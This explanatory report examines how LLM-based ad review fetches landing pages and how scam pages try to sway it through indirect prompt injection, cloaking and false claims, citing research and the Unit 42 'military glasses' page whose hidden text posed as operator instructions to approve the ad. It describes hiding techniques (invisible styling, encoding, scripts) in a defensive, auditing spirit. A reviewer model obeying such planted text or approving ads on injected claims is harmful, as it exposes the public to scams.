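# How malicious ads get past AI review that trusts the content it retrieves

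## How does automated ad review work, and what does it fetch?

Ad review is the set of checks that an online advertising platform runs on an ad, its advertiser and the page it leads to, in order to keep out ads that break the platform's policies. The checks start before the ad appears and may continue for as long as it runs. Some of the ads that break the rules are merely unwelcome, such as tobacco ads on a site that doesn't accept them. Others are malicious and draw people into a scam or onto a page that installs harmful software. There are far too many ads for people to check by hand. Google blocked or removed more than 8.3 billion ads in 2025, according to its *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them*. Large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do a growing share of the work.

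An ad consists of a creative (the text, image or video that users see) and a link to a landing page, the web page that opens when somebody clicks. In a scam, the harm is usually on the landing page or somewhere beyond it, so the platform fetches that page as well as reviewing the creative. But the advertiser or some other outsider controls the server that hosts the page, so the platform is checking advertisers partly with material that they or other outsiders supply.

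### From submission to serving

A garden furniture shop that wants to advertise on Google opens an account and submits a headline, a description, keywords, a photograph and the address of its landing page. According to Google's *About the ad review process*, review then begins automatically and covers all of these items, including the landing page itself. The ad's status is "Under review" until it either passes, becomes "Eligible" and starts to run, or is found to violate a policy and becomes "Disapproved", which prevents it from appearing anywhere. Most reviews take no more than one business day, and any edit to the ad starts the process again. Google also requires the landing page to be complete at the time of review, and explains how to hide a new page from search engines until its launch date. It is therefore quite normal for the reviewer to see a page that almost nobody else has visited.

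Ad platforms also review the advertiser's account. Google's *How automation is used in content moderation* lists past violations, user reports and the company's own investigations among the things it considers. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, checks the business account, the ad account, the Page and the user account, and can restrict any of them, according to its *Introduction to the Advertising Standards*. OpenAI, whose ChatGPT now carries ads, assesses at sign-up whether an advertiser is a legitimate business. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) mentions identity verification, account quality assessments and signals associated with fraud.

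A crawler, a program that requests web pages automatically, fetches the landing page. Google documents one that renders pages for its ad-quality and landing-page safety checks, which means it runs the page's code as a browser would, so that the result resembles what a visitor sees. This crawler ignores robots.txt, the file in which a website states which crawlers may enter. OpenAI's ad crawler follows the file, so OpenAI tells advertisers to allow the crawler there, and to exempt it from firewalls and from tests that ask visitors to prove they are human. OpenAI does not run ads whose pages its systems cannot evaluate. It may also use the fetched text to decide when an ad is relevant enough to show.

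The software then decides the clear cases itself and passes some of the others to people. At Google, trained staff review the cases that require an understanding of context, and their decisions are used to train the automated system. OpenAI escalates cases based on severity, potential risk and the system's confidence. Confidence is an unreliable trigger for deceptive ads, because the system may well be confident about an ad that has deceived it.

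Review can continue after an ad is approved. Meta may review an ad again while it is live, and warns that its review may not detect every violation. OpenAI monitors user feedback and automated metrics, and can pause an ad while it investigates. Two research papers describe deployed systems that include human checks. *ARGUS* (2026) describes a cascade in which an initial screen rejects some ads outright, a model reviews the rest against old and new policies, staff check a sample, and the compliant ads go live. In the video ad system described in *RAVEN* (2025), staff re-check a random sample of running ads, partly to find violations the model missed and to identify new kinds.

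An advertiser can appeal a rejection it thinks was wrong. Meta takes appeals through its Account Quality page, and in the *RAVEN* system a person makes the final decision on every appeal. Appeals can only correct wrongful rejections, because fraudsters don't contest approvals. When review wrongly passes a malicious ad, the correction has to come from re-checks, monitoring or the people who saw the ad.

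### Models, prompts and retrieval

For years the main automated tool in ad review was the classifier, a model that learns from labelled examples to recognise one kind of violation and returns a score. A large language model (LLM) is more general. It learns from a huge body of text to produce plausible continuations, then is trained further to answer questions and carry out requests. Many current LLMs also accept images and video. An LLM used to review ads is a reviewer model. Its prompt, which is everything it receives before it answers, might contain a policy, the ad and a question about whether the ad breaks the policy.

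The prompt often needs information that was not in the submission, so a separate step called retrieval fetches it. *A Multi-Stage Workflow for the Review of Marketing Content* (2026) describes a system that stores requirements for marketing texts. Software converts the draft under review and each requirement into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It then compares the draft with each requirement by computing their cosine similarity, a score that approaches 1 when two lists point in the same direction. The highest-scoring requirements are the most likely to apply. The system then builds a prompt from the text of the draft and one requirement, and the model decides whether the draft violates that requirement and explains why.

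In that workflow, the retrieved text is a policy that the reviewing side has chosen to apply, so there is little reason to distrust it. A landing page is less trustworthy because an outsider wrote it, but the model receives both as text in a prompt. Developers can label where the policy ends and the page begins, but the model must still have learned to treat the two differently.

### Google's designs from 2024

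The most detailed public accounts of LLMs in ad review come from Google engineers. These accounts are dated, since they describe models and pipelines from 2024 or earlier, but they still show the pressures that shaped such systems, above all cost.

*Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Qiao, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) describes a pipeline that used an LLM to review only some image ads, because reviewing all of them would take too much computing power. The pipeline first selected images that resembled known violations, came from accounts with a record of violations, or received a high score from an older model. It then removed duplicates, inactive images and images the LLM had already reviewed, grouped the rest into clusters, and sent only representatives of those clusters to the LLM. A tuned prompt asked the LLM a question such as whether the image contained sexually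 suggestive content. The pipeline converted the answer to a yes or no and applied it to similar images. It also stored labelled images so that later near-duplicates could receive the same label without a new review.

The engineers ran this on 400 million images from 30 days of traffic, for a single policy on sexual and similar content that Google calls "Non-Family Safe". About 400,000 images, or roughly one in a thousand, reached the LLM. Copying the verdicts doubled the number of ads with a violation label. The pipeline labelled about twice as many images as a non-LLM model did, with better precision, and helped remove more than 15 per cent of the image-ad impressions (single showings of an ad) that broke this policy. Much of the thousandfold reduction came from the filters, which set aside images that nothing had marked as suspicious, so it does not mean that each reviewed image stood for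 a thousand others.

*Zero-Shot Image Moderation in Google Ads with LLM-Assisted Textual Descriptions* (Luo, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a later Google system that put more steps before the LLM than its earlier design. The system compared each image with written descriptions of what a policy does and does not cover. Clear matches were decided automatically, unclear ones went to an LLM, and cases where the LLM had low confidence went to a human expert. The system then copied violation labels to similar images. On tobacco imagery, 90.8 per cent of its flags were correct, against 89.1 per cent for an existing classifier, and it found more of the violations.

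Both of these pipelines judged pictures. The system in *Advertiser Content Understanding via LLMs for Google Ads Safety* (Wallace, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) judged whole advertisers, using information beyond the ads themselves. Wallace, Dogra and colleagues reasoned that a person who knows a brand can interpret an ambiguous phrase in its ads, while a classifier that sees one ad at a time cannot. The system picked advertisers whose ads the existing classifiers seemed to flag too often. For each one, it assembled a profile from a selection of ads, targeting information, signals about the web domain and, where available, an entry in Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about people, companies and things. The paper also mentions giving the model website content, news coverage and social media presence, but its step-by-step account does not explain how any of this was collected. The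 LLM summarised the advertiser, described its products and decided whether it was violating the policy. It could also use what it had learned about the brand during training.

On a small hand-checked sample, the method reached 95 per cent accuracy. Its precision in identifying good advertisers was 97 per cent, so about three in every hundred advertisers it cleared were violators. Those are ordinary mistakes, and Wallace and colleagues report no test with advertisers who had arranged their public image to mislead. The lack of such a test matters more here because the method was meant to clear advertisers whom other systems had flagged, so wrongly clearing one overrides a warning.

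### How one wrong verdict spreads

Copying verdicts saves money, but it also means that one mistake can apply to a whole group of similar ads. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 ads carry nearly the same forbidden picture and that the model wrongly passes such a picture 5 per cent of the time. If the model reviewed each ad separately and its mistakes were independent, about 50 ads would get through. If it reviews one representative and the system copies the verdict to the rest, the average is still 50, but there is a 95 per cent chance that none gets through and a 5 per cent chance that all 1,000 do.

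Clustering can hinder attackers as well as help them. Wallace and colleagues note that bad advertisers exploit inconsistent enforcement by submitting many similar ads in the hope that some will pass. If a thousand ads are reviewed separately and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of passing, at least one is practically certain to pass. Clustering reduces the thousand tries to one. Separate reviews are unlikely to be fully independent, though, since a model that misreads one picture will probably misread a near-copy in the same way.

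In the pipeline that Qiao and colleagues describe, the LLM does not review the same image again on a later day, so a mistaken approval can stand until another check catches it. Random re-checks like those in *RAVEN* help. If staff check one in every thousand published ads, there is a 63 per cent chance that the sample includes at least one of the 1,000 bad ads. If they check one in a hundred, it is nearly certain. Once a person corrects the label, the copying mechanism can take down the other 999 as quickly as it approved them. These re-checks work only if the person reviewing an ad sees the same content as users.

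Two ads with the same photograph can lead to different websites, so a verdict on one landing page can't be reliably applied to the other. Qiao and colleagues judged only images. They said they were extending the technique to other formats, including landing pages, but didn't explain how the clusters would work there.

### What the platforms document now

Since then, models have gone from being used sparingly to being the first step in review. By the end of 2025, Google was instantly reviewing most new Responsive Search Ads (text ads it assembles from an advertiser's headlines and descriptions) and blocking harmful content at submission. Google credits its Gemini AI models and lists account age, behaviour and campaign patterns among the signals they use. It does not say whether the instant review includes the landing page or whether that check comes later.

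Meta is also shifting review from people to LLMs. The Financial Times reported in June 2026 that LLMs had already replaced half of Meta's requests for human review, and that the company aimed to replace nine in ten by the end of the year for certain types of content, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026) confirms that the plan includes ads. Social Media Today (2026) says the target covers virtually all decisions on posts and ads, which is more than heise's wording supports. In October, Meta added an LLM that looks for harmless-seeming ads suspected of steering people to illegal content, according to MediaPost's *Meta* (2026).

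The fullest recent technical account is *Summarize, Judge, Refine*, a September 2026 research paper by three Meta employees (Ahmed, Qin and Huang, 2026). It describes a reviewer made up of two models. A content model receives the ad's text, images and video, along with the landing page's text and screenshots. It writes a factual summary of the ad and another of the page, each 200 to 400 words long, and is instructed not to judge them. A policy model then reads the two summaries and a policy, and decides whether the ad is misleading. It never sees the ad or the page. This division lets a platform change a policy without retraining the content model, and it leaves a readable record of what each decision was based on.

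During training, the content model writes 16 candidate summaries of each ad and is rewarded for those from which the policy model reaches the right answer. Over several rounds, the content model learns to include the details that matter for the policy, while the policy model is retrained on the improved summaries and on synthetic ones that a third model has altered to create difficult cases.

The researchers trained the system on about 120,000 ads and tested it on about 2,000 with expert-corrected labels. Their main measure was the F1 score for honest ads, which combines precision (the share of cleared ads that were honest) with recall (the share of honest ads that the system cleared). A single model with a good prompt and no training scored 64.1 per cent. Splitting the job in two without training raised the score only to 64.9, while the full training procedure raised it to 79.3. A version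 trained on synthetic misleading ads instead of real ones reached 78.2.

The best version flagged about one honest ad in five and passed about one misleading ad in fifteen. These rates do not apply to ordinary traffic, because the published precision and recall imply that misleading ads made up roughly three quarters of the weighted test set. That share suggests the ads were already under suspicion. The paper covers one policy and one internal dataset, and does not state that Meta has deployed the system. It also does not report a test with landing pages written to influence the summary, although the policy model receives only the summary.

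The system's definition of a misleading ad also limits what it can catch. Under its instructions, the policy model labels an ad misleading only if the landing page is unrelated in meaning to what the ad promises. An ad for a fraudulent investment scheme that leads to a page about the same scheme would therefore pass this check. Other policies exist to catch such a scheme, but they need evidence about whether the offer is real, which comparing the ad with its landing page cannot provide.

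### Which inputs are known, and which are not

The possible sources of such evidence are only partly public. Google (2025) stated in a March 2025 clarification that it uses user complaints, consumer reviews, regulatory warnings and rulings, and other third-party sources when deciding whether an advertiser or destination breaks its policies. Meta and OpenAI are less specific. The table shows what each company documents.

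| Platform | The ad | The destination | The advertiser | Material from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Text, keywords, images, video | Landing page and website | Account age, past violations, behaviour, campaign patterns | User complaints, consumer reviews, regulatory warnings and rulings, other third-party sources |
| Meta | Text, images, video, targeting | Landing page or other destination | Business account, ad accounts, Pages, user accounts | User reports; "other information", unspecified |
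| OpenAI | Title, copy, media | Landing page | Verification, account quality, signs of fraud or abuse | User reports; origin of the fraud signals unspecified |

It is unknown whether any deployed reviewer model runs web searches. Google's list shows that outside opinion enters its decisions, but not how. A consumer review could reach the system through a database that Google maintains, a complaint, an employee who looked the company up, or a model that searched the web by itself. An outsider could exploit some of these routes much more easily than others, so an auditor would want to find out early which ones a system uses.

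### The three assumptions behind retrieval trust

Retrieval trust is a convenient label for the reliance that a reviewing system places on fetched material. It is a description and not an established technical term. For a landing page, that reliance comes down to three assumptions:

1. The page that the system fetched is the page that users will see.
2. The text on the page is material to judge, and not an order to follow.
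3. The page's claims, and the reputation of whoever stands behind them, are sound.

Platforms use rules to try to ensure that users see the same page the review system fetched. Meta's *Circumventing Systems* requires every part of an ad, including destination pages, to be available for review, and it forbids cloaking, the practice of showing reviewers one page and users another. OpenAI has a similar rule against hiding violations from reviewers. These rules give platforms grounds to punish a swap, but platforms still have to detect it. The pages can also differ without any deception during review, for example if someone hacks an honest shop's website a week after approval and changes the page.

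Automated ad review relies on the assumption that the model will treat page text only as material to judge. A human reviewer will be suspicious of a web page that tells reviewers to approve it, but a language model may follow the instruction because it was trained to follow written requests. Text placed in outside content to get this effect is called indirect prompt injection.

Soundness is the broadest of the three assumptions and the hardest to guarantee by technical means. A page can be identical for every visitor, contain no instructions, and still give false information about who runs the business. Favourable reviews that seem to confirm the page's claims may come from the people behind the page, and a respected web address may host material that its owner never checked.

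Each assumption can fail while the other two hold, and fixing one may not fix the others. Suppose the garden furniture shop takes payment and ships nothing. If it shows the crawler a harmless gardening blog and shows customers the fake shop, even a model that perfectly resists hidden instructions will approve the blog. If it shows everyone the same fake shop with fifty invented reviews, repeated visits from different connections will only confirm that the page stays the same.

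## How can a landing page give instructions to the model that checks it?

Indirect prompt injection is possible because a reviewer model receives its task and the landing page as one continuous text. The platform's crawler fetches the page and delivers the attacker's words to the model, so the attacker never has to type anything into the reviewing system.

The weakness is older than the use of LLMs in ad review. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining prompt injection*, traces it to May 2022, when the company Preamble reported it privately to OpenAI. The independent researcher Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" that September. In February 2023, Kai Greshake and five co-authors showed that text planted in retrieved content could compromise applications the attacker had never accessed directly.

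### Instructions and data in one stream

The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, an older attack on databases. An attacker types a database command into a field on a web form, such as the one for a surname, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending their own command and the surname to the database separately, so it never treats the surname as a command.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that comparing the two is dangerous because LLMs don't separate commands from data. An LLM breaks its whole prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the token most likely to come next. Training can make a model less likely to obey instructions in a web page, but David C thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never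 be fixed as completely as SQL injection. He calls LLMs "inherently confusable" and advises designers to limit what a confused model can do. That advice is hard to apply to ad review, because the model must at least return a verdict, and the verdict is what the scammer wants to control.

Developers label each part of a prompt as developer instructions, user messages or tool output, and a fetched web page usually goes under tool output. They also train models to give developer instructions more authority than tool output. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether such labels determine which role a model assigns to a passage. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five labels, recorded the model's internal activity, and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from that activity. Because the passages were the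 same under every label, the classifier could learn only from differences caused by the labels.

They then applied the classifier to a short conversation about gardening, in which the model had written out its reasoning before answering. The classifier identified the reasoning as reasoning with an average probability of 85 per cent. The figure was 83 per cent when the researchers removed all the labels, and 85 per cent when they labelled the whole conversation as user input. Inside the model, sounding like reasoning had the same effect as being labelled as reasoning, and style outweighed the label when the two conflicted. Similarly, text in the style of a user's request still registered mostly as coming from the user when it was labelled as tool output.

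This confusion also correlated with how models behaved. In 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2 per cent of the time when the classifier had measured the least confusion and 70 per cent of the time when it had measured the most. The correlation could have another cause, but in a separate experiment the researchers reworded injected text to keep its argument but remove the style it was imitating, and its success rate fell from 61 to 10 per cent. None of these tasks was ad review, but the finding is relevant because a reviewer model also has to distinguish the platform's text from the page's.

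The classifier needs access to a model's internals, which an outside auditor is unlikely to get. Researchers can also measure how well a model separates instructions from data by looking only at its outputs. *ASIDE* (2025), a paper on a model design meant to keep the two apart, uses a test set of 9,160 pairs of instructions and inputs. The tester inserts an unrelated instruction into each pair, once in the part meant for instructions and once in the part meant for data. A model scores well if it follows the inserted instruction in the first position and ignores it in the second. A model that ignores it in both positions gets no credit, so the test suits ad review, where the model must still follow the policy.

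Some misleading text would get past even a model that ignored every instruction on a landing page. Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026), in *Clouding the Mirror*, studied LLMs that look for phishing pages, which imitate a trusted company to steal passwords or other details. The attacks they tested included text that described the phishing page as a training exercise or a research project. They class this as prompt injection, although the text need not tell the model to do anything. A model can believe the false description without treating it as an instruction. In practice, instructions and false claims often overlap. A statement that somebody has already checked an ad can work as a hint to approve it or simply as a lie.

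### What a person sees and what the model reads

A browser builds a web page from source code, much of which never appears on the screen. The garden furniture shop's page shows photographs and prices, but its source may also contain a summary for search engines, descriptions of the photographs, programmers' notes and a menu that opens only when clicked. This hidden text is normal, and a model that reads the source may process all of it.

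Koide and colleagues call this difference "perceptual asymmetry". It matters to a scammer because a demand for approval in large letters might work on the model but would also put off customers, so the scammer has a reason to put it where only the model will find it. Some injected text is in parts of the source that browsers do not display, such as metadata and comments, or in page elements that the styling makes invisible. Other text is visible but easy to overlook, or is inside an image or the web address. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of web pages, reports that about 70 per cent of injections were in places that browsers never display.

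The model's input depends on how the reviewing software prepares the page. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise 100 pages with different injections, giving each model every page in four forms: plain text, the HTML source, the server's complete response, and a structured snapshot of the rendered page. Models followed the injected instruction most often when given plain text. Converting a page to plain text removes the markup that would show that a sentence was in a comment or hidden by styling, so the sentence looks like any other on the page.

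The complete response led to errors in about a quarter of the runs, and the HTML source in about a fifth, because these inputs were too long for some of the models. Part of the apparent safety of the longer formats therefore came from models that produced no usable answer, rather than from models that resisted the attack. An ad reviewer that fails in this way leaves the page unreviewed.

Screenshots leave out text that the browser doesn't draw, but a model may still read lettering in them that is too small or too faint for a person to notice. Koide and colleagues point out that better vision may help a model recognise a phishing page but also make it easier to influence with faint text. People also skip text they could easily read, such as the small print at the foot of a page, while a model may give it as much weight as the headline.

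The reverse may also happen, with a person seeing something the model misses. Malwarebytes' *Researchers found font-rendering trick to hide malicious commands* reports a way to hide commands using a page's fonts, and warns people not to rely on an AI's interpretation of a web page. An ad's landing page could use this trick to show visitors malicious commands while its source looks clean to the model reviewing it.

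An instruction to AI systems on an advertiser's page does not prove that the advertiser is dishonest. Khodayari and colleagues found many such instructions that site owners had apparently added to stop AI companies from reusing their text or to catch bots filling in forms. A security researcher may also quote malicious instructions to explain them. A rule that rejected every page containing instructions to AI systems would therefore produce false positives.

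### What an injection can do to a review

The most obvious aim is a false approval, in which the model returns a normal, readable verdict that is wrong. Koide and colleagues also tested text meant to get the model to refuse the task, for example by triggering its safety rules, to answer in a form the surrounding software cannot read, or to waste computation on a long, pointless task.

The last three don't get an ad approved by themselves. Their effect depends on whether the platform holds ads without a clear verdict or lets them run, as the table shows.

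| Effect | What the software receives | If ads without a verdict are held | If ads without a verdict run |
|---|---|---|---|
| False approval | A normal answer that finds no violation | The ad runs | The ad runs |
| Refusal | No verdict | The ad waits | The ad runs |
| Broken output | An answer it cannot read | The ad waits | The ad runs |
| Wasted computation | A late answer, or none | The ad waits, and others may be delayed | The ad may run before any review |

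OpenAI's rules bar ads whose pages its systems cannot evaluate, and Google keeps an ad "Under review" until it passes. Both policies suggest that an ad is held when its review can't be completed. But the published policies don't specify how the software handles a garbled answer from the model, and a programming mistake could make "no violation found" the default. An auditor could test this without writing an injection, by feeding the software an empty or unreadable answer and seeing what happens to the ad.

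Koide and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever the model failed to return a correct phishing verdict, including when it refused or produced unreadable output. That makes sense for a phishing detector, which fails if it doesn't flag a phishing page. In an ad system that holds doubtful cases, however, a refusal or unreadable output may only leave the ad in a queue, which helps a scammer much less than approval. The attack success rate from such a study can therefore be higher than that system's rate of false approvals.

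A model's explanation can be a poor guide to its verdict. In several of Koide and colleagues' tests, the model's written reasons still mentioned signs of phishing while the part of the answer that the software needed was corrupted. In six of Khodayari and colleagues' 5,200 runs, a model flagged the injected instruction and then followed it. A platform that records only whether its model detected an injection could therefore miss attacks that succeeded despite being detected.

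An injection can also affect the final decision without reaching the model that makes it. Koide and colleagues tested two narrower steps that phishing detectors use: deciding whether a page asks for login details and identifying the brand it claims to represent. Injected text disrupted both in some cases, and an error at either step can spread to the final verdict. In the two-model reviewer that Ahmed and colleagues built at Meta, the policy model similarly depends on the content model's summary. It never reads the landing page, so an instruction there cannot reach it unless the content model repeats it. But if the instruction makes the content model leave out something incriminating, the policy model may apply the policy correctly to a false summary.

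### The "military glasses" page

People had tried to influence other automated review systems before anyone reported an attempt on ad review. Job applicants hid instructions in their CVs to deceive screening software, and some academics later did the same in manuscripts in case an AI system helped review them, according to *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025).

In December 2025 Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a web page with hidden instructions for a system that checks ads. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, describes the page, which advertised "military glasses" with a fake special discount and fabricated comments. Clicking the discount button revealed a "Buy Now" button that led to a checkout page on a different website. Unit 42 calls the offer a scam, but doesn't report how many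 people bought the glasses or what they received.

The page's source contained 24 prompt injection attempts, all meant to make the system approve the ad. Some of the text was written to look like new instructions from the system's operator and included a claim that a compliance team had already validated the content. To hide or disguise the message, the author used styling to make some copies invisible, had the page assemble others only after it loaded, and encoded others or wrote them in several languages. The author also left labels in the code that numbered the attempts as layers and named the methods.

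The hidden text is strong evidence of intent. Customers have no use for a message about ad approval, so it only makes sense if the author expected an automated ad checker to read it. Despite its labels, the page was probably not a researcher's demonstration, which would hardly need fabricated comments and a link to a checkout. Unlike the CVs and manuscripts, this page combined hidden text with an attempt to take money from the public. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* has since described the same combination on other malicious sites, including a payment scam, that impersonate legitimate services and try to manipulate AI systems.

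The number of attempts is harder to interpret. Unit 42 explains it as a way to improve the odds, since only one copy has to get past the security tools and reach the model. The number may also mean that the author didn't know which method would work, because someone with a reliable method would have little need for so many others. The author may have been experimenting or may have copied a list of known tricks, and the labels are consistent with both.

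### Whether the attempt worked

Unit 42's report does not show that the glasses page got past an AI ad checker, although its heading and summary suggest that it did. The section on the page is headed "The First Real-World AI Ad Review Bypass with IDPI" (indirect prompt injection), and the summary calls it the team's first observed case of "ad review evasion". The text below the heading says only that the instructions were "designed to bypass" a review system. Unit 42 then says that it is "not aware of any confirmed real-world instances" in which such an attack has succeeded against a deployed ad checker.

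To Unit 42's knowledge, this was the first reported detection of a malicious page that tried to get past AI ad review in this way. Earlier attempts may have gone unnoticed. The report does not name the platform whose checker the page's author had in mind, and it includes no record of an ad submission or a verdict. Unit 42 rates this kind of attack as "high" severity, but it bases its ratings on the attacker's intent because it has limited visibility into which techniques succeed.

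Several secondary accounts miss this distinction. AI Productivity's *Palo Alto Networks Finds Prompt Injection Attacks Actively Weaponized Across the Web* states that the injection was "used successfully to defeat a commercial AI moderation system". That is wrong, as Unit 42 reports no such success and identifies no such system. The article also turns the 24 attempts into 24 separate techniques, although Unit 42 counted only 22 distinct techniques across all the pages it studied. Intelligibberish's *AI Agents Are Being Hijacked in the Wild* (2026) calls the page the "first confirmed case of AI ad review evasion", but Unit 42 confirmed only that the hidden text was present. HEAL Security writes that injection was "being used to bypass" a review system, which could describe either an attempt or a success. Google was more careful in reporting its own search of the web, describing what it found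 as attempts that would manipulate AI systems "if successful".

The attempt may have succeeded even though no success has been confirmed. Unit 42 examined the page from the outside, and ad platforms don't normally publish their verdicts on individual ads or the page copies their crawlers fetched. If a platform did approve an ad for the glasses, its own records would be the most likely place to find out why.

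Even an approval would not prove that the injection worked, because scam ads also pass review without hidden instructions. The model might have missed the scam, or the crawler might have received a different page. Proving it would require giving the same reviewer the page with and without the hidden text, several times each, and comparing the verdicts. Koide and colleagues took a similar precaution by checking that every model they used recognised 25 real phishing pages as phishing before they added injections to them. Unit 42 reports no such comparison for the glasses page.

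## How common are hidden instructions, and how often do they change a verdict?

The military glasses page is a single case, so it doesn't show how often ad platforms encounter such pages. Several teams have searched the wider web for instructions aimed at AI systems, but none sampled ads. Their figures are therefore better evidence of how far the method has spread than of how often it appears in ad review.

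### Searches of the public web

The clearest counts come from Khodayari and colleagues. They processed about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covering 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They searched for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection because running an AI classifier on that many pages would have cost too much. They sorted the 27,860 matches by hand, mostly in groups of near-identical cases, to remove tutorials, news articles and other pages that only discussed prompt injection. That left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts.

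This works out to about eight pages in a million, or one host in 87,000. Site operators wrote four-fifths of the injections themselves, and counting hosts makes more sense for those because an operator can put the same text on every page of a site. Counting pages is better for sites where many people post their own material, such as job listings.

Few of the injections resembled the text on the glasses page. To study the injections' purposes, the researchers added others found through two search engines for internet-connected servers, for a total of 15,387. More than half were meant to make AI systems produce garbage, such as random numbers or endless repetition. About 4,100 were meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material, 502 to get a positive review of something, and 13 to extract secrets. The researchers had no category for ad approval or content moderation.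 They derived their categories from the injections themselves, so a large group aimed at either would probably have received its own label. A few could still be among the 2,632 injections meant to override the model's task for no clear purpose.

Google also searched Common Crawl, a public web archive that adds 2 to 3 billion pages a month. It looked for known phrases, used its Gemini model to judge the intent of each match and whether the text seemed out of place, and had people check the results. It found pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to promote businesses or keep AI systems away, and malicious instructions, including some to steal data or delete files. Google described no attempts to influence ad review, but it searched only the public archive, not data from its own ad review system.

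Google published no counts, only a 32 per cent rise in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026, which could mean an increase from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. The security company Forcepoint ran a similar search at about the same time. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although Forcepoint thought that identical wording on several domains pointed to organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues found even heavier reuse, with 54 templates accounting for 95 per cent of their cases, but did not take it as evidence of coordination. The reuse could also come from people copying well-known phrases from one another.

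The newest search examined HTTP headers, which page surveys often skip. Headers are lines of technical information that a server sends with a page and that browsers don't display. In *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, Andrews (2026) checked the headers of 217 million responses from Common Crawl's September 2026 edition and found 7,959 sites whose headers addressed AI systems. Nearly all of them pointed to another resource, such as a file written for AI agents. Only 30 sites sent injection attempts, and 22 of those were pranks. Her company, Signals Corps, also read the files that 113,457 sites provide for AI systems and found two attempts.

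Site owners now routinely address AI systems, and very few of them are attacking anything. Andrews calculated that a detector that relied only on header names would have wrongly flagged 910 sites, thirty times the number that had sent an injection.

### What these searches miss

Common Crawl is a poor sample of the pages that ads lead to. It leaves out most social media because it skips sites that require a login or forbid crawlers. It finds new pages through links, site maps and feeds, but an advertiser can bring in every visitor through the ad without linking to the page anywhere else. Honest advertisers sometimes hide a new page until its launch, which Google's instructions allow.

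Monthly editions can also miss pages that are online only briefly. Most of the injections Khodayari and colleagues found had been online for a long time. When they looked up copies of the affected pages from a year earlier, two-thirds already contained an injection. That fits a blogger's running joke or a copyright notice better than a scam page that disappears after a week.

A site may also send its hidden text only to the AI system it wants to influence, and Common Crawl's crawler would then receive a page without it. Servers can try to sort visitors this way, and in Andrews's data 136 sites sent a header showing that they had classified the crawler as an AI bot.

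The largest gap may come from searching for phrases. This method finds familiar English wording but misses other languages, encoded text, lettering inside images and anything the researchers didn't think of. It also misses hidden text that contains no instructions. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) suggests how much of this text there could be. The study examined 196,682 CVs collected by the recruitment software company hireEZ. Its detectors looked for text, whatever its wording, that software could extract from the file but a person could not see on the page. A model then judged whether somebody had hidden it on purpose.

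About 1 per cent of the CVs contained such text. In more than 90 per cent of those cases, it contained material such as lists of skills or invented experience rather than instructions, so a search for typical injection phrases would have missed it. A landing page could likewise hide a claim that the seller holds a licence. None of the web surveys would have counted that page, although the claim might well affect a reviewer model.

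### Why a share of injections is not a share of ads

Only Unit 42, among these sources, publishes a figure for attempts to get past content moderation. In the data its security products collect, the most common aims were irrelevant output (28.6 per cent) and data destruction (14.2 per cent), followed by bypassing AI content moderation (9.5 per cent), though the accompanying chart's description gives this last share as 5.5 per cent.

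The higher figure, 9.5 per cent, is probably correct, because it brings the chart's total to 99.5 per cent, compared with only 95.5 if the share is 5.5. The lower figure would also put moderation bypass behind all five of the chart's other named categories, while Unit 42's text ranks it third overall.

Either way, the figure is a share of detected injections. It doesn't measure how many ads, or even scam ads, carry hidden instructions. Suppose a platform reviews a million landing pages, 100 of them contain an injection, and 10 of those injections target the reviewer. One injection in ten targets the reviewer, but only one page in 100,000 contains such an attack. If 10,000 pages contain an injection and 1,000 of those injections target the reviewer, the share of injections is still one in ten, but one page in 1,000 contains an attack. Many ads can also lead to the same page, so the share of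 ads can differ from the share of pages.

Unit 42 does not give the total needed to work out the second kind of figure. It also does not explain how it detected the injections or whether it counted pages or individual attempts. The glasses page alone contained 24 attempts, so if Unit 42 counted attempts and had about 250 of them, that page could account for the entire 9.5 per cent. The category also extends beyond advertising to any attempt to make an AI system approve a malicious web page.

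Zhang and colleagues started from CVs that people had submitted for assessment, which gives their study the kind of denominator that ad review lacks. They found hidden instructions in about one in a hundred, more than a thousand times the rate per page that Khodayari and colleagues found on the open web. Some of the difference comes from the CV study's broader detection method. Some probably comes from motive, because job applicants have good reason to expect software to read their CVs, while most people who publish a web page have no particular AI reader in mind.

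Advertisers resemble applicants in that respect, but we can't assume the 1 per cent figure applies to ads. Padding a CV with hidden keywords is easy and tempts many people who would never run a scam. A platform could measure its own rate by comparing the text its software extracts with what a visitor sees, using a random sample of submitted landing pages.

Koide and colleagues searched real phishing sites, whose operators have good reason to deceive automated detectors, and found no clear examples of injections aimed at LLM-based detectors. They then tested what would happen if phishing sites started using such injections.

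### Tests on phishing pages

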